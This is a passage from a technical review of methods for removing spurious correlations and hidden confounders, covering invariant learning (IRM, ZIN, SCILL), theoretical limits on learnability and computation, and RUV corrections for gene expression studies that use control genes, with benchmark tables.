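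They also bound the error from using $\hat{U}$ in place of $U$. Under regularity conditions, the bias is at most a constant times the typical distance between $\hat{U}$ and some invertible function of $U$. The bound is useful if the controls contain the hidden factor and nothing else of importance. If the controls respond to the target, $\hat{U}$ may contain part of the target, and collecting more data need not bring it closer to $U$. The procedure still estimates a well-defined association at fixed values of $\hat{U}$, but that association may no longer be the effect the analyst wanted. Du and colleagues apply the method to an experiment that disrupts autism-linked genes in thousands of single cells. They note that housekeeping genes could fail as controls there if the disruption were toxic enough to disturb the cell's basic functions.

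## Proofs that inputs and labels alone are not enough

Control genes work because the analyst brings in a fact from outside the data. Some machine learning methods instead use only inputs and class labels to guess which features are spurious. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that no method can do this for every dataset, because two processes can produce exactly the same data even when a different feature is spurious in each.

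### One dataset, two explanations

The counterexample has a label $Y$ that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that are also 0 or 1. Half the examples come from one environment and half from another, but nobody recorded which environment each example came from.

Under process A, the reliable feature $X_1$ matches the label 75% of the time in both environments. The spurious feature $X_2$ matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, or 85% over the pooled data.

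Process B reverses the roles of $X_1$ and $X_2$. $X_2$ matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while $X_1$ matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other, or 75% overall.

Under either process, the two features are independent for a given label, so the probability of each combination is a product:

| | Process A | Process B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features match the label | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 0.6375 |
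| Only $X_1$ matches | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 0.1125 |
| Only $X_2$ matches | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 0.2125 |
| Neither matches | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 0.0375 |

An analyst with unlimited pooled data would learn only these four probabilities. Suppose the model is then deployed where the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. A classifier that follows $X_2$ will be right 10% of the time if process A is the true one and 85% of the time if process B is. A classifier that follows $X_1$ will be right 75% of the time under A and 10% under B.

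Lin and colleagues then prove that the problem is general. They call a reliable feature *invariant* and define it as a direct cause of the label. They show that for any pooled distribution of inputs and labels that includes spurious features, some other process yields the same distribution, but with at least one of those spurious features as a direct cause of the label. This is plausible because a joint distribution doesn't determine the order in which its variables arose. If water usually appears with waterbirds, the frequencies are the same whether somebody picks a bird first and then a background to suit it, or the reverse.

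The theorem limits what inputs and labels alone can establish. Outside knowledge can still rule out the alternative process. Anyone who knows that Sagawa and colleagues pasted the birds onto the backgrounds, for example, can reject a process in which the background determines the species. A method can also succeed through an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for one explanation over another. Several methods assume that a model from standard training relies mostly on the spurious feature. The inputs and labels can't confirm this assumption, but the methods work on datasets where it happens to be true. Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state such preferences openly.

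### What environment labels add

If somebody had recorded the environments, the two processes would be easy to tell apart. Under process A, the match rate of $X_1$ stays at 75% while that of $X_2$ moves from 80% to 90%. *Invariant learning* is the general name for methods that look for features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, write the objective of these methods in a common form,

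$$\min_f \sum_{e} \lambda_e R^e(f) + \lambda \cdot \text{penalty}$$

where $R^e(f)$ is the loss of model $f$ in environment $e$, $\lambda_e$ is that environment's weight, and the penalty grows as the model's behaviour differs more between environments.

The best-known version is *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which seeks features on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment. Under process A, a classifier that uses $X_2$ should be 80% confident in one environment and 90% confident in the other, so no single confidence level is right for both, whereas 75% is right everywhere for a classifier that uses $X_1$. To measure the mismatch, IRM multiplies the model's output by a constant, set to 1, and computes how fast the loss in each environment changes as the constant changes. This rate is zero at an optimum, so IRM uses the sum of the squared rates as its penalty.

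V-REx, a closely related method, penalizes the variance of the loss across environments. A classifier that follows $X_2$ with 85% confidence has a cross-entropy loss of 0.51 in one environment and 0.34 in the other. One that follows $X_1$ with 75% confidence has a loss of 0.56 in both. Standard training would select the $X_2$ classifier because its average loss is lower, but a large enough penalty on the variance reverses the choice.

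### Colored digits with the roles reversed

Lin and colleagues tested the counterexample on images. Colored MNIST, a common benchmark of handwritten digits in red or green, matches process A, with shape as $X_1$ and color as $X_2$. They built a companion dataset, MCOLOR, that follows process B, so color is the reliable feature and shape is the spurious one. In both test sets, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

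The table compares standard training with two methods that work without environment labels. EIIL (Creager et al.) guesses the environments from a trained model's errors, and LfF (learning from failures) gives more weight to examples that a biased model gets wrong. IRM received the true environments. The last row is for a model given only the reliable feature. All figures are percent accuracy.

| | Shape reliable: training | Shape reliable: test | Color reliable: training | Color reliable: test |
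|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 86.4 | 14.5 | 86.3 | 80.1 |
| LfF | 76.7 | 21.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | 72.5 | 67.2 | 74.0 | 17.8 |
| IRM, true environments | 71.4 | 66.4 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| Reliable feature only | 75.2 | 72.1 | 85.0 | 85.0 |

Each method without environment labels had nearly the same training accuracy on both datasets, as expected, because the pooled training data follow the same distribution. IRM, the only method given environment labels, was also the only one whose training accuracy changed much, by more than 13 points.

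Color matches the label more often than shape does in both training sets, so a model from standard training relies on color both times. EIIL treats that reliance as a sign that color is spurious, which is correct for only one of the two datasets. LfF used color in both. Every method without environment labels scored below the 50% expected by chance on one of the two test sets.

On the usual benchmark, where shape is reliable, EIIL scored slightly higher than IRM did when given the true environments. A researcher who ran only that half of the experiment could easily conclude that environment labels are unnecessary.

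### Finding environments through an auxiliary variable

Lin and colleagues propose a compromise between full environment labels and none. Many datasets include extra information about each example, such as when or where it was collected. Their method, ZIN, uses this *auxiliary variable* $Z$ to infer the environments.

A function $\rho(Z)$ assigns each example to $K$ environments, in fractions that add up to 1. The method then trains a shared classifier $\omega$ on the chosen features $\Phi$, along with a separate classifier $\omega_k$ for each environment. If the separate classifiers do better than the shared one, the features must relate to the label differently in different environments. The objective is

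$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\{\omega_k\}}\ R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_k(\omega,\Phi)-R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\Big]$$

where $R$ is the average loss over all the data and $R_k$ is the part of it that comes from environment $k$. The sum in brackets is the penalty. The method picks the division into environments that makes the penalty as large as possible, and the features that keep the total small in spite of this.

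The two-feature example can show what the trade looks like. If process A is true and $Z$ reveals the environment, the best achievable values are as follows:

| Features in use | Loss | Penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 0.562 | 0 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.423 | 0.0100 |
| Both | 0.354 | 0.0085 |

A model that uses both features has the lowest loss, and its penalty looks negligible. Using $X_1$ alone is best only when $\lambda$ is above about 24. The penalty needs a large weight here because the two environments are not very different.

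Whether the method finds the reliable features depends on two conditions. In these conditions, $H(Y \mid \cdot)$ is the lowest loss any classifier can reach with the listed information, $X_v$ denotes the reliable features, and $X_s^k$ denotes any one spurious feature.

- For every possible $\rho$, $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$. Once the model has the reliable features, knowing the environment does not help it predict the label.
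- For each spurious feature, some $\rho$ makes $H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z))$ at least a fixed positive number. Some division of the data by $Z$ exposes that feature as unstable.

Control genes have to meet two similar conditions. Lin and colleagues prove that their two conditions are sufficient if $\lambda$ lies in a suitable range, the classifiers are flexible enough, every feature adds some information about the label, and adding a feature never removes an existing penalty. They also prove, under slightly different assumptions, that both conditions are necessary for ZIN. If the environment carries extra information about the label, ZIN drops a reliable feature. If no division exposes a spurious feature, ZIN keeps it, because it improves prediction without incurring a penalty. The proofs cover models that select from a list of separate features, with an extension to linear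 combinations of them. They don't cover deep networks that learn their own features, and Lin and colleagues point out that IRM lacks such a guarantee even with known environments.

Constructing $Z$ from the inputs and labels breaks the first condition. $\rho$ could then put every waterbird in one environment and every landbird in the other. The label would never vary within an environment, so the separate classifiers would be perfect and every feature, including webbed feet, would incur a penalty. The same happens if $\rho$ can assign each training example individually. Lin and colleagues count EIIL as a case of this, because it gives each example its own weight.

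They advise including as much recorded information as possible in $Z$, but leaving out anything that directly causes the label or results from it. Any path from $Z$ to the label should run through the reliable features. For a photograph, the time, the coordinates or the temperature might qualify. Whether a variable qualifies is a judgment about causes, and the analyst can't test it on the data without already knowing which features are reliable.

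An experiment on satellite data suggests that the choice of $Z$ matters. The model had to classify land cover in Africa after training on other continents. With location as $Z$, ZIN reached 66.1%, compared with 58.3% for standard training. With climate variables as $Z$, it reached 62.5%, below EIIL's 64.8%. Climate helps predict land cover, so it violates the first condition.

Lin and colleagues also simulated data that changed over time. The reliable feature matched the label in either 80% or 90% of examples throughout. The spurious feature matched it in 99.9% of examples in the first half of the period and in 70%, 80% or 90% in the second. In all six combinations, accuracy in the worst of four test environments differed by at most 0.7 points between ZIN, given time as $Z$, and IRM, given the true environments. EIIL's results closely followed its inductive bias. Its worst-environment accuracy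 was 16.8% when the reliable feature was the better predictor by about 5 points, 46.7% when the two features were about equally good, and 59.4% when the spurious feature was better by about 15 points.

On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognize smiling when it correlated with gender. Standard training reached 47.6% accuracy in the worst test environment. ZIN did no better with one other annotation as $Z$, but it reached 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM, with environments based on the gender labels, reached 75.0%. One of the seven annotations was high cheekbones. Smiling raises the cheeks, so this annotation seems to break the rule against using effects of the label, and part of ZIN's improvement may come from a variable that the theory would exclude.

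### When the groups come from a model's errors

Many methods have no auxiliary variable and divide the training data by whether a *reference model*, which supposedly relies on spurious features, gets each example right. Examples it gets right form the majority and the rest form the minority. Lin and colleagues' theorem rules out any general guarantee for this approach, but it doesn't establish what the division must achieve when the reference model does rely on spurious features. Chen and colleagues derived two requirements, assuming that the reliable and spurious features are independent for a given label.

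*Falsity exposure* means that every spurious correlation with the label must vary across the groups, whether it involves a single spurious feature or a function of several. If one stays the same in every group, the best solution that invariant learning can find will use that feature or function alongside the reliable features.

Invariant learning on groups inferred from a reference model fails when there is more than one spurious feature. Suppose 1,000 photographs show equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds. The background matches the species in 95% of them and a photographer's watermark matches it in 80%, and the two are independent for a given species. A reference model that uses both will follow the background whenever they conflict, because the background is the better predictor. The majority group is therefore the 950 photographs with a matching background, and the minority group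 is the other 50. The watermark matches the species in 760 of the 950 and in 40 of the 50, which is 80% in both groups. Invariant learning therefore discourages use of the background but not the watermark. Chen and colleagues prove this for any two binary spurious features of unequal strength that are independent for a given label.

*Label balance* means that the mix of labels must be the same in every group. The reason lies in Bayes' rule. When the groups depend only on the spurious features and the label,

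$$P(Y \mid X_v, g) \propto P(X_v \mid Y)\,P(Y \mid g)$$

for each group $g$. Suppose a certain foot shape is three times as likely to appear in a picture of a waterbird as in one of a landbird. In a group with equal numbers of the two, a picture with that foot shape has a 75% chance of showing a waterbird. In a group that is 90% waterbirds, the chance is 96%. Even a perfectly reliable feature therefore looks unstable if the groups have different proportions of labels, and the penalty discourages the model from using it. Groups that depend on the label do no harm of this kind if the proportions are equal.

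Real data can violate this badly. MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must judge how the two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Models trained on it tend to predict that one does follow whenever the sentences share many words. When Chen and colleagues applied EIIL's grouping to MNLI, the ratio of one label to the other was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other.

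Their own method, SCILL, replaces the majority/minority split with finer groups, in two steps:

1. Sort the examples by the reference model's output, and keep splitting each group at its median until a statistical test no longer finds a difference in output between the labels within the group.
2. Within each group, weight every example by $P(y)/P(y \mid g)$, so that all groups have the same mix of labels.

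In the bird example, the ideal result is one group for each combination of background and watermark. The group with a water background and the watermark typical of waterbirds would contain 380 waterbirds and 5 landbirds. Neither the background nor the watermark can distinguish the two species within this group, because both are the same in every picture. After reweighting, the 5 landbirds together count as much as the 380 waterbirds. This is close to group-balanced training, except that the reference model's output replaces the missing background labels. It depends just as heavily on a few conflicting examples.

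Chen and colleagues prove that SCILL's best solution doesn't depend on the spurious features for a given label, provided the reference model uses only spurious features and predicts as well as they allow. They tested SCILL on digits with two spurious features, a color and a small patch. They deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a perfect model would score about 75%. The table shows test accuracy in percent, with settings chosen on data like the training set ("similar data") or like the test set ("test-like data"). Every method except standard training used IRM's penalty.

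| | Similar data | Test-like data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 50.6 | 54.5 |
| EIIL | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| True majority and minority | 50.7 | 63.9 |
| SCILL | 62.5 | 67.5 |
| SCILL without reweighting | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| SCILL with a purely spurious reference model | 61.1 | 70.2 |

Even a perfect majority/minority split did no better than the one EIIL inferred, so the problem is the split itself, not how accurately a method finds it. SCILL's advantage also disappeared without the reweighting.

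The gain was smaller on language. Chen and colleagues trained models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, a dataset in which shared words are a misleading clue. With settings chosen on data like MNLI, standard training scored 64.9%, EIIL 65.4% and SCILL 69.1%. Reweighting EIIL's groups to balance the labels didn't help, which suggests that those groups also fail to expose some spurious correlations. But the reference model used syntactic features that researchers had designed by hand to capture the shortcut, so someone had already identified the unwanted dependency, at least roughly, before the method was applied.

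### How different the environments must be

Recorded environments don't guarantee success either, because they may be too similar. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how much data an analyst needs when the environments are known, which is an easier problem than working without environment labels.

In their model, each example has $d$ dimensions, of which $k$ contain the reliable features. The rest are spurious and follow

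$$X_s^{(e)} = \mu^{(e)}\,Y + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is noise and the vector $\mu^{(e)}$ sets how strongly each spurious feature follows the label in environment $e$. Zhou and colleagues summarize the differences between environments in a number $\gamma$, based on the largest gap in a spurious feature's average between two environments once the reliable features are held constant. If $\mu^{(e)}$ is the same everywhere, $\gamma$ is zero and no amount of data can identify the reliable features. Otherwise, the critical number of examples per environment is proportional to

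$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. With less than half the critical number, every method has some dataset on which its error stays above a fixed level. With more than twice that number, the error of the best method shrinks as the data grow. Halving the difference between environments quadruples the data requirement, while halving the number of environments only doubles it. A few very different hospitals could thus be more useful than many similar ones.

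The proof requires the differences between environments to cover every spurious direction, which is falsity exposure in a linear setting. If the hospitals differ greatly in their scanners but not in how they position patients, a model can still rely on the positioning. Covering $d-k$ directions takes at least $d-k+1$ environments, so a problem with 20 features, 4 of them reliable, needs at least 17. Fewer can suffice if the spurious features vary in some simpler pattern, but then the scaling formula doesn't apply.

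Zhou and colleagues' simulations mostly used 20 features, 4 of them reliable, and only 4 environments, so they don't meet the formula's assumptions. Diversity still mattered more than anything else they varied. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of reliable features the method selected from 20% to 100%. Increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 raised it from 70% to 100%.

Their evidence from photographs is harder to interpret. On Waterbirds, IRM's worst-group accuracy was 74% on a "low diversity" version of the dataset and 86% on a "high diversity" version. But the high-diversity version also had a weaker overall correlation between bird and background, and standard training, which ignores environments, improved even more, from 68% to 84%. Much of IRM's improvement may therefore come from the weaker correlation.

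It is worth measuring how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between environments before blaming the algorithm. This works on a network's internal features as well as on raw inputs. If the correlations barely vary, more data from the same environments is unlikely to help.

### Whether a computer could find the answer

Even where the data determine the answer, finding it might take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct datasets in which an exhaustive search identifies the one reliable direction from a moderate number of examples, but the search's running time grows exponentially. They prove that any method whose running time grows only as a power of the problem's size would solve a problem they assume to be hard. Two environments are enough for the construction.

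The hard problem is *sparse recovery*, which means finding the few coordinates, among many irrelevant ones, that together predict the label. Zhou and colleagues add one spurious coordinate to each such example. This coordinate is easy to detect because its covariance with the label changes between environments. The hard part is finding the reliable signal, so the theorem gives little reason to think that removing the unwanted dependency is itself hard. Zhou and colleagues also list kinds of structure that make fast recovery possible, such as spurious features whose correlations with the label visibly change between environments. They think Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds roughly fit this description.

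The hardness assumption may not hold, and researchers have recently had to reconsider several others like it. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula with three variables per clause.

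Instead of that hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues assume directly that a certain kind of sparse recovery has no fast solution. They motivate this assumption with the *planted clique* problem, in which someone links every pair in a small set of points within a random network of $m$ points, and a solver must find the set. Researchers believe that no fast algorithm can do this when the set is much smaller than $\sqrt{m}$. Zhou and colleagues say that their assumption doesn't follow from known results about planted cliques, so it could be false even if that belief is correct.

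The refutation does not settle the planted clique problem either way. It concerns worst-case formulas and exponential time, whereas the planted clique conjecture concerns typical networks and polynomial time. A brute-force search already finds planted cliques in roughly $m^{\log m}$ steps, far fewer than an exponential number, and the open question is whether anything can do much better. The new algorithms for 3-SAT take

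$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps for $n$ variables, which Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, describe as only "slightly subexponential". They show that many lower bounds based on the old hypothesis survive in a slightly weaker form under an older one from 1990. On the blog where Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) appeared, Lance Fortnow adds that the new algorithm does not speed up every problem in the same class, and that a false hypothesis can still have true consequences.

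Other work supports the planted clique conjecture. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026) lists proofs that several restricted families of algorithms cannot solve the problem, and notes that researchers have used the conjecture to argue that other statistical tasks are hard, including a sparse form of principal component analysis. After the refutation, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) still relied on a version of the conjecture to build an encryption scheme, and reported that no known algorithm finds such small cliques in polynomial time.

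A fast algorithm for sparse recovery would remove Zhou and colleagues' computational barrier, but not their result on how different the environments must be, which holds even with unlimited computing power. Lin and colleagues' counterexample also holds regardless of computing power, because the pooled data do not contain the distinction the analyst needs.

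## Gene expression studies with known answers

Geneticists can't check an estimate of a hidden factor against the real one if the real one was never recorded. Instead, they test a correction on studies where they know some other part of the answer, such as that certain genes must differ in expression between two groups, or that no gene does.

### What each test can detect

*Positive controls* are genes known to respond to the target. If the target is sex, genes on the X and Y chromosomes can be used, since only men normally have a Y chromosome. The analyst ranks all genes by how strong the evidence is that they differ between men and women, then counts how many of the top 40, say, lie on a sex chromosome. If the count rises after a correction, the correction has made real differences easier to detect. But the analyst can't tell from the count how many of the other top genes are false positives,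 and a method that finds the sex-chromosome genes may still miss subtler effects.

To test a method for false positives, analysts can randomly split similar samples into two groups, so that no gene should differ between them beyond chance. Gerard and Stephens obtained the uneven p-values described earlier this way. However, a method that erased every difference in the data would also pass this test. Random groups also rarely correlate strongly with a hidden factor, so the test reveals little about severe confounding.

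Researchers can also measure missed discoveries by adding effects of known size to some genes after the random split. This puts artificial effects into data whose hidden factors are real. The researchers also choose which genes serve as negative controls, so the controls are valid by construction.

A histogram of p-values can help check a correction without a known answer. Genes that don't respond to the target should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and responding genes should add a peak near 0. Any other shape suggests a problem. But a flat histogram can also mean that the correction removed the target along with the hidden factor, and a single histogram can look uneven by chance, as those from the random splits did.

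### Men's and women's brains

Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2012), in *Using control genes to correct for unwanted variation in microarray data*, tried RUV-2 on several studies of sex differences in the brain and concluded that it did as well as or better than other methods, including SVA and ComBat. Speed, Gagnon-Bartsch and Jacob (2013), in *Removing Unwanted Variation from High-throughput Omic Data*, give figures for one dataset, with tissue from five men and five women, taken from three brain regions and measured in three laboratories on two types of chip. Of the 90 planned measurements, 84 are available. The negative controls were 799 housekeeping genes.

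The table shows how many of the 40 top-ranked genes were on the X or Y chromosome. The two RUV-2 rows differ in the algorithm used for the factor analysis.

| | Raw data | After standard preprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7 | 13 |
| Linear regression | 6 | 16 |
| SVA | 6 | 17 |
| ComBat | 14 | 17 |
| RUV-2, singular value decomposition | 22 | 20 |
| RUV-2, EM algorithm | 22 | 22 |

SVA did no better than plain regression on the raw data. RUV-2 also beat ComBat, which needs recorded batches, although RUV-2's lead shrank after preprocessing. A recorded batch label can be too coarse. In a separate quality-control study, six sites measured the same two RNA samples five times each. Speed and colleagues found that whatever varied between the sites also varied within one of them, so adjusting for site would not have removed the variation within that site.

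A second comparison, on the raw data, included a measure of false positives. The last column presumably uses the usual 5% threshold, in which case the ideal value is 5.

| | X or Y genes in the top 100 | False positives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10 | 0 |
| SVA | 12 | 0 |
| LEAPP | 19 | 1 |
| RUV-4 | 29 | 12 |
| RUV-rinv | 28 | 6 |

RUV-4 found the most positive controls here and would have ranked first on that measure alone, but it also had the highest false-positive rate. RUV-rinv, a variant that doesn't require the analyst to choose the number of factors, found one fewer positive control and had half the false positives.

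Laboratory and sex are almost unrelated in this dataset because nearly every person's tissue went to all three laboratories. This makes the dataset an easier test. The hidden factors mostly add noise that hides real differences, so a good score is weak evidence that a method can handle confounding. Speed and colleagues also list the count of sex-chromosome genes as one way to choose the number of hidden factors. If they chose it that way for RUV-2, its score is somewhat inflated.

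Another of their examples used mice with an inherited disease that destroys the light-sensitive cells of the retina. Retinal genes should become less active as the cells die, but a standard analysis found no significant decline in any of them between two and eight months. After an RUV correction, the analysis found declines in several, including genes specific to cone cells, and later independent work confirmed these declines.

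### Effects added to real samples

Gerard and Stephens ran a larger comparison with the 1,000 most active genes in muscle samples from GTEx, a public collection of human tissue data. They drew 6, 10, 20 or 40 samples, split them at random into two groups, and added effects to none, a tenth or half of the genes. Sequencing produces counts of RNA fragments, so they could make a gene look half as active in one group by discarding each of its fragments in that group with probability one half. They gave each method either 10 or 100 genuine control genes.

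Gerard and Stephens tested 46 procedures, which included plain regression and several types of RUV, each with different ways of estimating uncertainty. They did not test SVA. Every type of RUV was better than plain regression at ranking affected genes above unaffected ones, though the gain was small with only three samples per group. RUVB, the Bayesian version, performed best overall. With few controls, RUV-2 did worse than RUVB in small studies, and RUV-4 did worse than RUVB in large ones. They found that how uncertainty was estimated often mattered more than which type of RUV was used.

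The calibration results were less encouraging. A 95% interval should contain the true effect for 95% of genes. In the median dataset, coverage was between 94% and 97% for plain regression and for the best version of every type except RUV-4. But coverage varied widely between datasets and was often far below 95%. An analyst has only one dataset and can't tell whether its intervals have poor coverage. Coverage varied less with more samples and more controls.

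One remedy is to rescale the standard errors until the control genes show as much variation as they should. This worked well with 100 controls and a large sample, but with 10 controls it often made the intervals too narrow, and increasingly so as the sample grew. These results came from tests with perfect controls and random groups, which Gerard and Stephens call a "best-case" scenario.

### When the target is unobserved too

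An analyst who wants to discover new tumour subtypes has no target to put in the regression. A simple approach, naive RUV-2, estimates the hidden factors $\hat W$ from control genes, regresses every gene on $\hat W$ alone, and subtracts the fitted values. This also removes any part of the target that correlates with $\hat W$.

Jacob and colleagues soften the correction by adding a penalty on the loadings:

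$$\min_{\alpha}\ \|Y-\hat W\alpha\|^2+\nu\|\alpha\|^2$$

This is *ridge regression*. If a pattern in $\hat W$ has size $d$, the correction removes a share $d^2/(d^2+\nu)$ of the data along it, so it removes more along patterns that are strong among the control genes. With $\nu=1$, it removes 90% along a pattern of size 3 but only 20% along one of size 0.5. An iterated version also estimates the target's effects, for example by clustering the corrected data, and uses that estimate to improve the next correction.

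Their other estimator gets the loadings of the hidden factors from a factor analysis of the differences between replicates. The analyst regresses each sample's control-gene measurements on those loadings to estimate the hidden factors in that sample, then subtracts the factors' effect from all genes.

Jacob and colleagues first tested both methods on simulated data, where the right answer is known. The data had 100 samples and 10,000 genes, including 100 control genes, plus ten extra samples with two replicates each. The table shows the squared error of the cleaned data relative to the size of the true signal, so 0 is perfect. "Poor controls" means the method received every gene except the real controls. In the middle column, the correlations between the target and hidden factors were 0.99 and 0.80.

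| | Unrelated | Strongly correlated | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| ComBat | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Naive RUV-2 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Naive RUV-2, poor controls | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Ridge | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Ridge, poor controls | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Ridge, iterated | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Replicates | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Replicates, poor controls | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

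(The iterated row is for the version that also updates its estimate of the hidden factors.)

The ridge result in the last column doesn't show that the method distinguished the target from the hidden factor, which are identical there. In this simulation the wanted and unwanted effects are equally large, so halving everything along their shared direction would leave half of the unwanted effect and remove half of the wanted one. Each of these errors contributes a quarter of the original squared error, so the total falls by half, from 0.68 to 0.34.

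The replicate method had nearly the same error in every column, and poor controls did not increase it. The error came from having only ten pairs to learn from. Jacob and colleagues conclude that replicates are safer, but that good control genes remove more unwanted variation unless there are very many replicates.

They then used three real datasets: the brain samples, the glioblastoma tumours described earlier, and rat liver and blood samples. In each, they hid a known grouping from the correction and checked whether clustering could recover it. For the brain samples, the grouping was sex, and the error score ran from 0 to 1. Without correction, the samples clustered by laboratory and then by brain region, and the error was above 0.95. Subtracting the average for each combination of laboratory and region removed those clusters, but the samples still didn't separate by sex.

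The replicate method used 106 differences between samples from the same person. It was the only method to separate men from women perfectly, but only when the clustering used very few genes. With more genes, it did about as well as naive RUV-2, and the ridge method did better than both. Iteration improved the ridge method further.

Some of those 106 pairs came from different brain regions, so the method treated brain region as unwanted, though another researcher might want to study it. The choice of ridge penalty matters similarly, since the brain samples clustered by region when $\nu$ was large and by sex when it was smaller. If there is no stated target, the settings partly determine what counts as unwanted.

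A simpler use of replicates is to include the same reference sample in every batch. In *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies using a reference-material-based ratio method*, the analyst works on a logarithmic scale and subtracts the average of the batch's three reference measurements from every other sample in that batch. Unlike the batch's overall average, the reference doesn't depend on which subtypes the batch contains, so subtracting it preserves the differences between subtypes. The subtraction removes only effects that shift the reference and the other samples by the same amount.

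### Artificial controls that responded to the treatment

Spike-ins should be the most trustworthy negative controls, because a laboratory adds the same artificial RNA to every sample. An analyst who relies on them assumes that the target doesn't affect their counts and that unwanted variation affects them in the same way as it affects genes. In *Normalization of RNA-seq data using factor analysis of control genes or samples*, Risso, Ngai and colleagues (2014) examined a standard set of 92 spike-ins and found problems with both assumptions.

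One dataset compares two commercial RNA samples, one of them from human brain. Technicians prepared each sample for sequencing four separate times, producing four *libraries*, and sequenced each library 16 times. At every sequencing centre, spike-ins made up a larger share of the sequenced fragments in the brain sample. The other dataset has three treated and three untreated groups of zebrafish, and the spike-in share was consistently higher after treatment. Sequencing measures shares, not absolute amounts, so one possible reason is that treated cells contain less RNA of their own and the same quantity of spike-in takes up more of the total.

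The spike-ins also changed differently from the genes between two untreated zebrafish libraries, though neither should have changed much. A common normalization method adjusts samples until their spike-ins agree. Here, it moved the measured differences for most genes away from zero, so the two libraries appeared to differ across much of the genome.

RUVg, a version of RUV-2 for sequencing counts, gave more plausible results with the same spike-ins. It uses them only to estimate the hidden factors, then estimates each gene's loading separately, so genes and spike-ins can respond to those factors with different strengths. It still requires that the target not affect the spike-ins. Only 59 spike-ins were available for estimating the factors, and RUVg did better with a larger set of ordinary genes as controls.

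For the two commercial samples, Risso and colleagues checked their estimates against qRT-PCR, which measures one gene at a time. Every version of RUV estimated the differences without bias, including the one based on spike-ins, while the common method was severely biased. But the samples are so different that the researchers could identify the differing genes fairly well even without correction. A stricter test compared libraries made from the same RNA, where no gene should differ, and the p-values were evenly spread only after RUVg.

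No such gold standard exists for the zebrafish. RUVg found 475 differentially expressed genes that a standard normalization had missed, and these genes grouped the fish by treatment. It also rejected 61 genes that one unusual library had led the standard method to report. Both results are encouraging, but they can't rule out the bias that arises when controls respond to the target.

### Choosing control genes from the data

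If neither spike-ins nor the list of housekeeping genes can be trusted, an analyst can use *empirical controls*, which are genes that show little sign of responding in a first analysis. *Transcriptome analysis of human brain tissue identifies reduced expression of complement complex...* compared six people with Rett syndrome, a neurological disorder, to six people without it. Its analysts ranked the genes by how much they differed between the two groups, discarded the top 5,000, and used the rest as controls for RUV-2.

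This has the same weakness as SVA, because the first analysis is still confounded. It also relies on the same assumption, that few genes respond.

A few bad controls may do little harm if that assumption is true. In the brain dataset, about 3% of the housekeeping genes were on the sex chromosomes, compared with 4% of other genes, so the housekeeping genes were hardly better controls than the others. RUV-2 still worked, presumably because only a small minority of genes responded.

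RUVs, another method from Risso and colleagues, estimates hidden factors from the variation among samples that share the same target value. It is much less sensitive to the choice of control genes, and in their data it worked well with every gene as a control. *How data analysis affects power, reproducibility and biological insight of RNA-seq studies* also reports good results using every gene, but warns that this makes proper randomization essential and that the method fails if batch and target coincide completely.

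Risso and colleagues suggest that RUVg should still work when batch and target are completely confounded, given reliable control genes. This can't be right if the batch effect is constant within each batch, because the estimated factor would then equal the target. RUVg could help only if the hidden factor also varies within batches, as it did at one site in the quality-control study.

Positive controls can help an analyst choose a method, and they don't have to involve the target. *Multiple sclerosis risk variants regulate gene expression in innate and adaptive immune cells* compared several versions of RUV by how many of 193 links between genetic variants and gene activity each recovered. Two earlier studies of the same cell type had established those links. This is a good test of whether a correction reduces noise, but it is less informative about whether it removes a hidden factor that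 correlates with having multiple sclerosis.

### How many hidden factors to remove

*Removing Unwanted Variation from Microarray Data with Negative Controls*, a Berkeley dissertation, describes choosing the number of factors as the main difficulty with RUV-2. It reports that RUV-4 is relatively insensitive to this number, and combines RUV-4 with a different way of estimating each gene's variance so that the analyst no longer has to choose the number. The RUV software can estimate the number automatically, but Gagnon-Bartsch warns in its manual, *Detect and Remove Unwanted Variation using Negative Controls*, that this estimate will often be a poor choice for RUV-2.

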